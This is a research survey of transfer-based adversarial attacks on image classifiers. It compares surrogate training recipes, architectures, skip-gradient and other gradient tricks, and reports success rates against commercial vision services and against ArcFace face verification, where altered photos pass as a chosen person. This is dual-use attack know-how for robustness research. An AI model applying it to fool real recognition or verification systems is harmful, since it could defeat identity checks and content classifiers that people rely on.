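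They also used a slightly robust ResNet18 as the teacher, with a training budget of 0.1. Its student beat it in targeted attacks by 6.9 to 18.1 points, although the student never trained on adversarial examples. If a slightly robust model already exists, training the student takes about as much compute as standard training. But they didn't report targeted results for a student with a standard teacher, so it isn't clear how much the teacher's robustness contributed.

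The method also worked on face verification, where a model decides whether two photos show the same person. On ArcFace, a widely used system, photos altered at 8/255 using an ordinary surrogate passed as another chosen person 60.6% of the time. The rate was 69.9% with soft labels alone and 76.8% with both soft labels and CutMix.

### Why softened labels can help or harm

The surrogate's loss gradient suggests one reason. If $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$ and $y$ the true label, then

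$$\nabla_xL=\sum_{j\neq y}q_j\left(\nabla_xz_j-\nabla_xz_y\right)$$

The attack pushes the image away from the true class and toward each wrong class in proportion to the probability the surrogate gives that class. Label smoothing trains the surrogate to give all wrong classes the same probability, so the attack at first pushes the image toward all of them equally. A target model with standard training gives more probability to classes that resemble the true one, and a distilled student learns comparable probabilities from its teacher.

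This can't be the whole explanation, because two label-smoothed models should then have similar gradients, and the average cosine between their gradients was only 0.022. Label smoothing also trains the network to give exactly the same output for every image of a class. The network can do this by keeping its output almost constant around each training image, which leaves a small gradient whose direction is largely accidental. A teacher's probabilities vary from image to image, especially when the images are mixed, so the student has to learn how they change.

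Results with AutoAttack, which doesn't rely on the cross-entropy gradient alone, give some support to the second idea. When Zhang and colleagues used it against ResNet50 at 8/255, mild label smoothing lowered success only from 62.9% to 54.3%, whereas under PGD success fell from 79.9% to 47.5%. The AutoAttack drop is about the size of the variation between seeds. Much of the harm from label smoothing may therefore be specific to PGD.

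Mild CutMix still lowered success to 39.6% under AutoAttack, so its main fault is probably something else. CutMix usually sets labels by the area each image fills, regardless of what the patch shows. A rectangle of grass cut from a photo of a dog still adds "dog" to the label, whereas a teacher model's label can reflect the grass. Yang and colleagues make the related point that CutMix's usual labels ignore every class except the two in the mixture. Neither group tested these explanations directly, so the reason remains uncertain.

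### Surrogates trained for transfer

A student learns to copy a teacher's outputs, and better transfer is a side effect. Qin, Xiong and colleagues, in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, train for transfer itself. The attacker starts with one or more ordinary models $F_1,\dots,F_N$, called source models, and trains a new surrogate $M_\theta$ so that attacks on it fool them:

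$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta,x,y)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $A(M_\theta,x,y)$ is the adversarial example that an attack produces on the new surrogate. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Attack the current meta-surrogate to turn a batch of images into adversarial examples.
2. Run those examples through the source models and compute their losses.
3. Work out how a change in the meta-surrogate's weights would have changed the examples, and so the losses.
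4. Move the weights in the direction that raises the losses.

Ordinary PGD blocks the third step, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the sign of every gradient component as it was, so the derivative is zero. During training, Qin and colleagues therefore replace the sign of the gradient $g$ with

$$\frac{g}{\sum|g|}+0.01\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{g}{\mathrm{mean}|g|}\right)+0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$$

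The first two terms change gradually with the weights, and the third ensures that almost every pixel moves by at least some minimum amount. After training, the attacker uses ordinary PGD.

For a single small step, this amounts to optimizing gradient similarity directly, using the source models in place of the unknown target. The objective does not reward correct image classification.

Qin and colleagues report that attacks using their meta-surrogate succeed much more often than existing methods against both standard and adversarially trained targets, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an attack budget of 15/255. None of the ten methods they compared it with used a slightly robust or SAM-trained surrogate, so it is unclear whether training a meta-surrogate, which requires second derivatives through every step of the attack, beats those simpler options.

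### Evidence from commercial vision services

All these experiments used targets that researchers had chosen and could inspect. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They combined different surrogates with nine attack algorithms, for a total of 180 settings, and made examples from the same 200 images in each setting. The two tasks were recognizing objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying a person's gender.

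The services return several labels of their own, each with a confidence score, so Mao and colleagues listed which labels were acceptable for each class. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label scored above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. They did not exclude images that the service got wrong before the attack.

They found no strong link between transfer and either data augmentation or adversarial training. In their regression for object recognition, augmentation changed the success rate by 0.4 percentage points and adversarial training by 1.0. For gender, adversarial training lowered the success rate by about two points. The service alone explained 64.5% of the variance in the object results. Adding pretraining, augmentation and adversarial training brought this to 65.6%, and adding the attack algorithm brought it to 89.9%.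 They conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They used the same scoring code to test their ImageNette surrogates on three of the services, with these untargeted success rates at 16/255:

| Surrogate | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Mixup | 10.8% | 39.6% | 33.8% |
| CutMix | 10.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
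| Label smoothing | 12.0% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 24.0% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial training, budget 5 | 16.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% |

On Alibaba's service, success ranges from 29.2% with CutMix to 82.6% with slight adversarial training. Adversarial training with the larger budget gives 60.0%, still above the standard surrogate. At 8/255, it gives 15.6%, slightly below the standard surrogate's 18.6%.

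The two studies hardly conflict on augmentation. Mao and colleagues used colour changes, flips, rotations and changes of perspective, none of which alters the label. In the laboratory results, the methods that altered labels reduced transfer the most, and Cutout, which leaves labels unchanged, reduced it the least.

The disagreement over adversarial training is harder to settle. Mao and colleagues averaged over nine attacks, three of which search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate and so produce examples that rarely transfer from any surrogate. For object recognition, they also retrained only the last layer of their pretrained surrogates, so adversarial training couldn't change the features in earlier layers. Yet its estimated effect was just as small for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch (0.5 points). They tested only one version of adversarial training, and a method can easily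 show no effect at one training budget even if it helps at another and harms at a third.

Damage to the images may also have masked differences between surrogates. Mao and colleagues tried random noise that shifted every colour value by a tenth of its range, about 25/255, and kept the first pattern that fooled the surrogate. This noise succeeded on 39.1% of images against Google and 25.4% against Alibaba, more than many of their gradient attacks. The surrogate's gradients matter less when random noise works that well.

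The effect of the surrogate also depends on the service being attacked. On Amazon's service, with perturbations limited to 8/255, adversarial examples from every surrogate that Zhang and colleagues tested, including their best combinations with SAM, succeeded between 7.8% and 11.4% of the time.

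## Convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP models

Most of the surrogates so far were ResNets, but an attacker can also choose a different architecture, including newer networks that hardly use convolution. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su and colleagues tested transfer between 306 pairs of convolutional ImageNet models. Most adversarial examples transferred only within one family of architectures, such as the ResNets, but examples from VGG, an older and simpler design, transferred widely. In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues found that examples did not readily transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

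### How the three families process an image

A convolutional network applies the same small filters, often three pixels wide, at every position in the image. Each output in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. The network can combine information from opposite corners of the image only after many layers.

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 of them. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix to get a vector, and then mixes the vectors by attention:

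$$z_i'=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vz_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the vector for patch $j$, $V$ is a learned matrix, and the score $s_{ij}$ depends on the vectors of patches $i$ and $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ therefore change from image to image, and any patch can influence any other even in the first layer. Swin, a popular variant, limits attention to windows of neighbouring patches and gradually merges them, which makes it more like a convolutional network.

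MLP models such as MLP-Mixer and ResMLP also cut the image into patches, but they mix them with weights that stay the same for every image. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain network without convolution or attention.)

These differences affect the gradients that PGD follows. If $E$ is the matrix that turns the pixels $x_p$ of patch $p$ into its vector $z_p$, then

$$\nabla_{x_p}L=E^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_p}L$$

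The model applies the same matrix $E$ to every patch, so the gradient is weighted toward the pixel patterns that $E$ amplifies most, and these patterns line up with the patch grid. A perturbation made from this gradient should work well on a target model that divides the image along the same grid. A convolutional network's filters overlap, so its gradients are less likely to follow such a grid.

Transformers and MLP models may also have similar gradients deeper in the network. A change to the image can affect a transformer's output through the patch vectors or through the attention weights. The derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at $a=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $a=0.99$. When attention concentrates on one patch, the weights hardly respond to small changes, so the layer behaves much like one with fixed attention weights, which would make the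 transformer close to an MLP model. Good transfer between the two is therefore plausible, though the size of the effect is unclear from this reasoning.

### Transfer within and across families

Transfer varies widely even among convolutional networks. Zhao and colleagues used PGD at 16/255 on a ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples, which fooled DenseNet-121 on 79.6% of images, VGG-19 on 72.7% and Inception-V3 on only 43.6%. All these networks classified every clean image correctly. They suggest that Inception-V3 is harder to fool because its architecture is relatively complex, with filters of several sizes side by side and two auxiliary classifiers. Its larger input images (299 pixels wide instead of 224) may also have contributed.

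In PGD tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B was almost as hard to fool as the transformer Swin-B with adversarial examples made on a standard ResNet-50. Whether a target is convolutional therefore seems to be a weak predictor of how easily such examples will fool it.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four convolutional surrogates and two transformers with seven untargeted attacks, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of them, with GI-MI first in each cell and AFA second. GI-MI is a momentum attack that runs a few preliminary steps to initialize its momentum. AFA, the group's own attack, averages gradients at many points near the image to find a flat peak in the surrogate's loss.

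| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | MLP-Mixer | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 67.6 / 91.5 | 56.3 / 91.9 | 76.5 / 91.1 | 46.3 / 65.3 | 35.6 / 72.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 72.5 / 95.7 | 56.9 / 92.3 | 76.3 / 92.2 | 44.1 / 67.0 | 33.1 / 74.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.3 / 97.9 | 65.8 / 95.1 | 92.5 / 98.2 | 41.7 / 62.3 | 31.1 / 68.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0 / 96.2 | 68.2 / 95.8 | 90.3 / 98.1 | 43.4 / 64.3 | 31.3 / 70.3 |
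| ViT-B/16 | 80.0 / 89.8 | 77.8 / 90.8 | 87.6 / 91.7 | 89.8 / 96.7 | 96.7 / 99.5 |
| Swin-T | 72.4 / 94.7 | 64.6 / 94.3 | 81.6 / 94.7 | 67.2 / 93.2 | 69.3 / 97.6 |

Adversarial examples from ViT-B/16 and Swin-T fooled both MLP models more often than those from any convolutional surrogate, by at least 14 percentage points under all seven attacks. With GI-MI, for example, examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ResMLP 96.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those from the best convolutional surrogate.

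How well the transformers work as surrogates depends on the target. With GI-MI, examples from ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2 about three times as often as they fooled ResMLP, while examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ResMLP more often than MobileNet-v2. If surrogates differed only in overall strength and targets only in overall vulnerability, examples from both surrogates would fool the same target more often, so the pairing must also matter.

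The patch grid may explain why, with GI-MI, adversarial examples from ViT-B/16 transfer to the MLP models so much better than those from Swin-T. ViT-B/16 and the usual versions of both MLP models use patches 16 pixels wide, whereas Swin-T starts with patches only 4 pixels wide. But with AFA the gap shrinks to 3.5 points on MLP-Mixer and 1.9 on ResMLP, so a shared grid is not essential. ViT-B/16 is also larger than Swin-T, which could contribute to the gap.

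Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern more loosely to differences in how convolutional networks and transformers extract information. They don't describe how each model was trained, so shared training recipes could also explain the pattern. Developers tend to train transformers and MLP models with similar recipes, which use much stronger data augmentation than those for the classic convolutional networks.

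Adversarial examples transfer unevenly between convolutional networks and vision transformers. With GI-MI, examples from ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 66.6% of the time, but examples from Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 only 20.4% of the time. Much of this gap arises because ViT-B/16 is a hard target. When the same examples were tested on ResNet-101, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 75.6% for those from ViT-B/16 and 59.7% for those from Inception-v3.

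Source models more closely related to the target can still have a large advantage, but its size varies between families. With GI-MI, examples from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-101 99.0% of the time, about 39 points more than those from Inception-v3. The advantage was much smaller within the Inception family, where examples from Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 66.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those from ResNet-50.

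All these rates are for untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. None of the experiments is reported to have excluded images that the target misclassifies even without an attack, so comparisons between targets are less reliable than comparisons between surrogates. None of the experiments used one transformer to attack another.

### Skip connections

Some differences within a family come from particular parts of the design. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add something to their input:

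$$z_{i+1}=z_i+f_i(z_i)$$

The residual branch $f_i$ contains the convolutions. The skip connection carries $z_i$ past this branch unchanged, and gradients can also bypass the branch during backpropagation.

Dongxian Wu and colleagues used this in *Skip Connections Matter* (2020). Their skip gradient method (SGM) leaves the network's predictions unchanged but weakens the part of the gradient that comes through the residual branches. With $J_i$ for the Jacobian of $f_i$ and $n$ blocks, the attacker computes

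$$\left[\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(I+\gamma J_i\right)^{\top}\right]\nabla_{z_n}L$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary gradient. Multiplying out the product for three blocks gives eight paths from the output back to the input. One path uses only shortcuts, three go through a single residual branch, three go through two branches, and one goes through all three. With $\gamma=0.5$, these paths have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The more branches a path goes through, the less it counts.

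Wu and colleagues argue that the gradient through the shortcuts carries more information from the lower layers, and that this information transfers better. The residual branches contain more that is specific to the surrogate, and these effects can compound because the branches' Jacobians multiply along each path.

Zhao and colleagues compared SGM with plain PGD and with two other methods that change how the attacker uses the network. LinBP ignores some activation functions when computing gradients. IAA tunes the strength of the skip connections and uses smoother activation functions. All the attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255.

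| Method | Inception-V3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| SGM | 57.0% | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| LinBP | 82.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| IAA | 90.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

SGM raises success against every target by 11 to 14 points without retraining. The larger gains of LinBP and IAA suggest that the activation functions matter at least as much as the shortcuts. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever an activation switches on or off, and LinBP and IAA both reduce the effect of those jumps. This fits the evidence that adversarial examples from smoother surrogates transfer better.

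The gains don't seem to come from a closer general resemblance to the target. Zhao and colleagues compared the outputs of six versions of ResNet-50 with those of the targets, and the versions whose adversarial examples transferred better were mostly less similar to the targets. The comparison covers only one network, but it is a reason not to judge a surrogate by how closely its ordinary outputs match the target's.

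On the same ResNet, adversarial examples made with SGM transfer better than those made with the ordinary gradient, which includes the residual branches in full. This does not show that networks with skip connections are better surrogates than networks without them. VGG has no skip connections, yet it was the best surrogate family in Su and colleagues' tests. Vision transformers and MLP models do have skip connections, so an attacker can use SGM on them too.

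### Batch normalization

The original VGG networks also lack batch normalization, which most later convolutional networks use. It rescales each channel $z$ inside the network:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v}}+b$$

During training, $\mu$ and $v$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images, and the network learns $a$ and $b$. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so batch normalization multiplies the gradient through the channel by $a/\sqrt{v}$. This factor is large for a channel that varies little.

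In the earlier two-feature example, the standard deviation was about 1.41 for the ears and about 0.11 for the faint tint. Batch normalization with equal values of $a$ would give both a standard deviation of 1. If a network then weighted them equally, its gradient would be almost 13 times as large for the tint as for the ears. A network without batch normalization could reach the same result with a very large weight on the tint, but ordinary training would take longer to get there.

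*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz et al., 2021) reports both effects and attributes them to a shift toward non-robust features. This explanation is incomplete, because sharing non-robust features with the target should help transfer. Batch normalization could reduce transfer only if it also leads the surrogate to use fragile features that other networks don't share.

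Removing batch normalization usually makes a network harder to train, so developers may also have to change the learning rate or the initial weights, and those changes could themselves affect transfer. VGG networks differ from ResNets in skip connections and batch normalization, and they have far more weights than most ResNets, so their success as surrogates can't be credited to any one of these differences.

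### Why transformers seemed to be weak surrogates

Early tests with vision transformers (ViTs) suggested that they were worse surrogates than convolutional networks. Naseer and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, attribute this to the attacks. A standard ViT makes its prediction from a vector called the class token, which collects information from the patches in every block. An ordinary attack uses only the prediction after the last block. Naseer and colleagues also make a prediction from the class token after each earlier block and attack all the predictions together, which turns one transformer into something like an ensemble. They add a small module to refine the earlier class tokens, because these were never trained to give good predictions.

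Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the usual training recipe makes transformers worse surrogates. Developers typically pretrain a ViT on a very large dataset and then fine-tune it with strong augmentation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with convolutional surrogates, Mixup and similar methods made the surrogates' gradients less similar to those of ordinary models, and the same could happen with transformers.

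Adversarial examples made on vision transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) transferred much better than those made on standard versions, even though the SAM models were less accurate. The comparison used four public ImageNet models: ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which differ in patch size, and a SAM-trained version of each. The targets were standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks, attacked with perturbations of up to 16/255 using PGD and a stronger attack that adds momentum and random resizing.

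This result makes it hard to blame the attacks alone, since neither attack was designed for transformers and the improvement came from the surrogate. But it doesn't show that SAM caused the improvement, because the recipes differed in other ways:

| | Standard ViTs | SAM versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | On a large dataset | None, trained from scratch |
| Augmentation | Mixup and RandAugment in fine-tuning | Not the standard fine-tuning recipe |
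| Sharpness-aware training | No | Yes |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotations and colour shifts. Any of the three differences could have helped. The results with convolutional surrogates give reason to suspect both SAM and Mixup, but the role of pretraining is less clear. The natural control would be a ViT trained from scratch without SAM or strong augmentation. Testing a pretrained ViT fine-tuned with SAM would show whether pretraining matters.

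The two explanations are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues present theirs as a complement. Adversarial examples from a transformer with a poor training recipe could still transfer better if the attack used all its blocks. One could compare the two causes by running Naseer and colleagues' attack on both versions of ViT-B/16. If the attack closed most of the gap between them, better use of the architecture could make up for a poor recipe. If it improved both versions equally, the attack and the recipe would affect transfer independently.

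The newer results also cast doubt on the premise that transformers are weak surrogates. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests with GI-MI, ViT-B/16 was the best of the six surrogates against DenseNet-121, a convolutional target, at 77.8%. The four convolutional surrogates reached 56.3% to 68.2%. But with AFA, ViT-B/16 was the worst of the six against the same target, at 90.8%. AFA improved every surrogate but helped the convolutional ones more, partly because ViT-B/16 started higher and had less room to improve. The reversal still shows that a ranking of architectures under one attack may not hold under another.

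Zhang, Wang and colleagues say they built AFA around convolutional surrogates and that developing attacks that work equally well on transformers is a future goal. This partly supports Naseer and colleagues, because a new attack developed mainly on ResNets and Inceptions can make transformers look weaker. The rankings may also depend on which ViT-B/16 weights each group used, as they do on the choice of ResNet-50 weights.

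### Architecture when the training is the same

The cleanest comparisons with fixed training come from small convolutional networks. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, the training of the ResNet18 surrogate affected transfer far more than the architecture of the standard target did. But all the networks were convolutional, and the surrogate was always a ResNet18, so these tests don't show how a transformer would have performed.

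Adversarial examples from a better-trained source model don't always transfer well to other architecture families. Examples that Gubri and colleagues made with a SAM-trained ResNet-50 fooled other ResNets far more often than they fooled ViT-B. Architecture may explain much of this gap, but the ViT was also trained differently from the ResNets, which could explain some of it.

ConvNeXt-B is the hardest model to place in a simple division into families. Its training recipe is close to Swin's, which suggests that the recipe explains much of its resistance to examples from ResNet-50. But its architecture also includes parts of the transformer's design, such as splitting the image into patches at the start, so this comparison can't separate the effects of recipe and architecture either.

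Architecture probably affects which targets a surrogate fools, because training recipes would have to differ in a very particular way to produce such a strong match between ViT-B/16 and the MLP models. It is unknown how much of the gap between families would remain if the models were trained the same way. Architecture also can't be judged apart from robustness, since adversarial training can make the same network a very different surrogate.

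To measure the effect, researchers could train a ResNet, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer on the same images with each of several recipes, and then attack every combination. If the patch-based architecture matters, the ViT should keep its advantage in attacking the Mixer even when all three networks share a recipe. If the recipe matters more, a ViT trained like a ResNet should fool ResNets about as often as another ResNet does. Transformers usually train poorly without large-scale pretraining and strong augmentation, so a recipe that suits the ResNet may produce a bad ViT. SAM could help, because Chen, Hsieh and Gong found in 2022 that transformers trained with it could outperform ResNets even without large-scale pretraining or strong augmentation.

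## Accuracy, size and capacity

An attacker who has chosen a type of network still has to choose a size. ResNets, for example, commonly have between 18 and 152 layers, and the deeper ones usually classify ImageNet photographs more accurately. The evidence doesn't support always choosing the most accurate surrogate available, or always choosing the largest.

### What "capacity" means in different papers

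Researchers use "capacity" and "complexity" for several properties, so their results can look more alike than they are.

- Test accuracy is the share of new, unperturbed images that the model labels correctly.
- Parameter count is the number of weights that training can adjust. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use it as a rough measure of capacity. (This is a different group from the ones behind the skip gradient method and LRS.)
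- Depth is the number of layers, which Mao and colleagues call complexity.
- Width is the number of filters per layer, which Mądry and colleagues call capacity.
- The complexity of the loss surface, in Demontis and colleagues' sense, is how much the loss varies between surrogates trained on different samples of data.

A deeper model can have fewer parameters than a shallower one. A convolutional layer with $k \times k$ filters, $c$ input channels and $c$ output channels has $k^2c^2$ weights, so doubling $c$ quadruples the weights, while doubling the number of such layers doubles them. VGG-16 has 16 layers and about 138 million weights, while ResNet-152 has 152 layers and about 60 million.

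Demontis and colleagues claim that less complex surrogates usually transfer better, but they varied complexity through settings such as regularization strength, without changing the number of weights. Their claim is therefore not about small networks. Zhang and colleagues connect this kind of complexity to input smoothness, since a smoother loss should have fewer and wider local peaks within the attack budget. On that reading, a large network trained with a gradient penalty may be less complex than a small one trained normally.

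### Do smaller surrogates transfer better?

Wu and colleagues attacked a VGG-19 with adversarial examples made on many pretrained ImageNet models, using a perturbation budget of 15/255. They excluded VGG surrogates so that similarity to the target's architecture wouldn't affect the comparison, and used 5,000 images that all the models classified correctly. The best surrogates had both low test error and few parameters. Those with high error or many parameters did much worse.

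They also tested six networks against each other. The table shows success rates (in per cent) under the iterative attack for the smaller, then the larger, surrogate from each family.

| Target | ResNet-18 → ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | VGG-13 → VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | | 63.8 → 56.3 | 26.8 → 26.1 |
| ResNet-101 | | 50.7 → 54.6 | 10.8 → 11.1 |
| VGG-13 | 58.0 → 41.6 | 58.7 → 56.0 | |
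| VGG-16 | 51.7 → 40.0 | 57.8 → 55.9 | |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.2 → 46.9 | | 15.9 → 16.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.8 → 43.2 | | 11.7 → 13.2 |

Adversarial examples from the smaller surrogate transfer better in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Their advantage is largest against the VGG targets, the family that Wu and colleagues chose for their larger comparison. Examples from the larger surrogate transfer better every time against ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161. Large surrogates could be better suited to large targets, but the pattern disappears with the single-step attack, so it may well be chance.

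Transfer was also far from symmetric. DenseNet-121's examples fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while VGG-13's fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that similar decision boundaries can't explain this, because similarity is the same in both directions. But if one target is more vulnerable than the other, transfer could be asymmetric even if similarity mattered a great deal. Here the source model clearly contributes too, since ResNet-18's examples fooled DenseNet-121 49.2% of the time.

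VGG's poor result conflicts with Su and colleagues' finding that VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best surrogates in both targeted and untargeted attacks. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues used VGG versions with batch normalization, which Benz and colleagues found to reduce transfer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Size had its clearest effect in small networks trained on handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers, each 500 units wide, and used the single-step attack with a budget of 40/255. Against a target with no hidden layers, the success rate fell from 52.9% for a surrogate with two hidden layers to 47.3% with four and 31.2% with eight. Each extra layer also added about 250,000 weights, so the drop could be due to depth, parameter count or both. On CIFAR-10, the trend had exceptions among the deeper ResNet surrogates when the target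 was ResNet-20.

Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why depth hurts transfer. They separately found that a locally uneven loss harms transfer, so a plausible explanation is that the gradients of deeper networks fluctuate more from point to point. If so, averaging the gradient over nearby images should help deep surrogates more than shallow ones.

Mądry and colleagues also report that transfer decreases as capacity grows, but they widened the surrogate and the target together, so the target may have caused the whole drop. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) makes this more likely, since it found that networks with more filters have smaller input gradients. In the small-step approximation, a target with a smaller gradient is harder to fool, whichever surrogate is used.

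### An ideal depth, or one lucky network?

Mao and colleagues think a surrogate can be too simple as well as too complex. On their ten-class object task, a two-layer network of the kind Demontis and colleagues used classified only about 15% of test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Against a VGG-16 they trained themselves, a ResNet-34 surrogate beat both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and a statistical test supported both differences. Against the commercial services, the three ResNets were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on average.

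Mao and colleagues then attacked the services with VGG surrogates of four depths. The success rate was 7.8 percentage points higher with VGG-16 than with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. They conclude that the appropriate depth is in the middle.

This looks more like a peculiarity of one network than an effect of depth, since three extra layers are unlikely to add nearly 8 points and the next three to remove them all. The p-value below 0.001 comes from repeated attacks with the same surrogates, so it isn't evidence of how another VGG-16 would do. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences between two similarly trained surrogates. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, the error bars for the standard surrogate over three random seeds reached about 5 points at 16/255. Those surrogates all started from pretrained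 ImageNet models, so networks trained separately from scratch might vary more.

Newer experiments on ImageNet haven't settled the question. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) includes 36 architectures, but its transfer tests use only small surrogates, such as MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, against larger targets. With a momentum attack at 16/255, examples from the standard surrogates reduced the standard targets' average accuracy to 32.9%. Small surrogates can evidently fool large targets, but without large surrogates for comparison, the tests can't show that small ones are better.

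In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests with the GI-MI attack, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 scored within 3.3 points of each other against five targets from other families, and each did better in some of the comparisons. Miller and Vosoughi found that ResNet18 was the strongest of their five surrogates on average, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' findings, but the five architectures differed in much more than size.

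### Why accuracy stops predicting transfer

A source model needs some accuracy for its adversarial examples to transfer. A network that has learned nothing about the task is unlikely to respond to the same patterns as the target, so its gradients would be useless to the attacker.

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that accurate models must have similar decision boundaries, because each approximates the true boundary well. But test accuracy measures this only at natural images, and adversarial examples exist because a model's boundary differs from the true one near those images. If one network classifies 94% of images correctly and another 95%, both must be right on at least 89% of them. Their gradients on those shared images can still be almost perpendicular, as they were for ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

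In Zhang and colleagues' study, correlations between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer success ranged from −0.26 to 0.29. The correlation fell for each of the eight targets as the attack budget grew, and all eight were negative at 16/255. This is probably a side effect of the training methods they compared. Several penalties that smooth the loss lower accuracy slightly and help transfer most at large budgets, while Mixup and CutMix raise accuracy and harm transfer.

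These weak correlations don't show that accuracy is unimportant, because Zhang and colleagues compared only accurate surrogates. They limited the strength of the gradient penalties so that every penalized model stayed above 90%. Restricting the range of a variable in this way can hide its effect. Suppose that each extra point of accuracy raises transfer success by $b$ points, that accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ across the surrogates, and that unrelated causes add variation with a standard deviation of $u$. The correlation is then

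$$r=\frac{bs}{\sqrt{b^2s^2+u^2}}$$

With $b=0.6$ and $u=10$, if the surrogates' accuracies are spread evenly from 10% to 95%, $s$ is about 24.5 and the correlation is 0.83. If they are spread evenly from 90% to 95%, $s$ is about 1.4 and the correlation is 0.09. Each point of accuracy has the same effect in both cases, but in the narrow range accuracy changes success by at most 3 points, which is small compared with the variation from other differences between surrogates.

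Nearly every published surrogate is accurate, so an attacker is usually choosing within a narrow range of accuracy. A one-point difference is a poor reason to prefer one good model over another, but it doesn't follow that a surrogate with 50% accuracy is good enough.

A small sample can also hide an effect. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines accuracy under direct attack instead of clean accuracy. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy against AutoAttack and selected ten, one at random from each tenth of the ranking. Correlations between this accuracy and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the transfer attacks, and the paper concludes that accuracy under attack isn't a significant factor. But with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86.

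### Better generalization and better transfer

Wang and Farnia's explanation of spectral normalization concerns generalization, not accuracy. Researchers often measure generalization by the gap between training and test accuracy, but a model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. A network that guesses at random on a ten-class task gets 10% on both sets, so it has no gap.

Zhang and colleagues' counterexample is strong data augmentation. Their most heavily augmented surrogates had the smallest generalization gaps but the worst transfer. They were also slightly more accurate than the standard surrogate on CIFAR-10, so low accuracy can't explain the poor transfer. This refutes a general rule that better generalization means better transfer. However, augmentation also turned the surrogates' gradients away from those of the targets, so better generalization could still help when everything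 else stays the same.

The theory doesn't imply such a rule either. A surrogate whose examples transfer 5% of the time on both training images and new ones would satisfy Wang and Farnia's bounds.

### When size, data and recipe change together

When developers release a larger model, they rarely change only its size. They often also use more training data, stronger augmentation and a longer training schedule, any of which could affect transfer.

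Zhang and colleagues' four vision transformers, which have nearly the same number of weights, show how misleading a comparison by accuracy can be. The last column gives average PGD success at 16/255 across six convolutional targets.

| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard recipe | 84.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/32, standard recipe | 80.7% | 39.3% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 80.2% | 60.6% |
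| ViT-B/32, trained with SAM | 73.7% | 55.0% |

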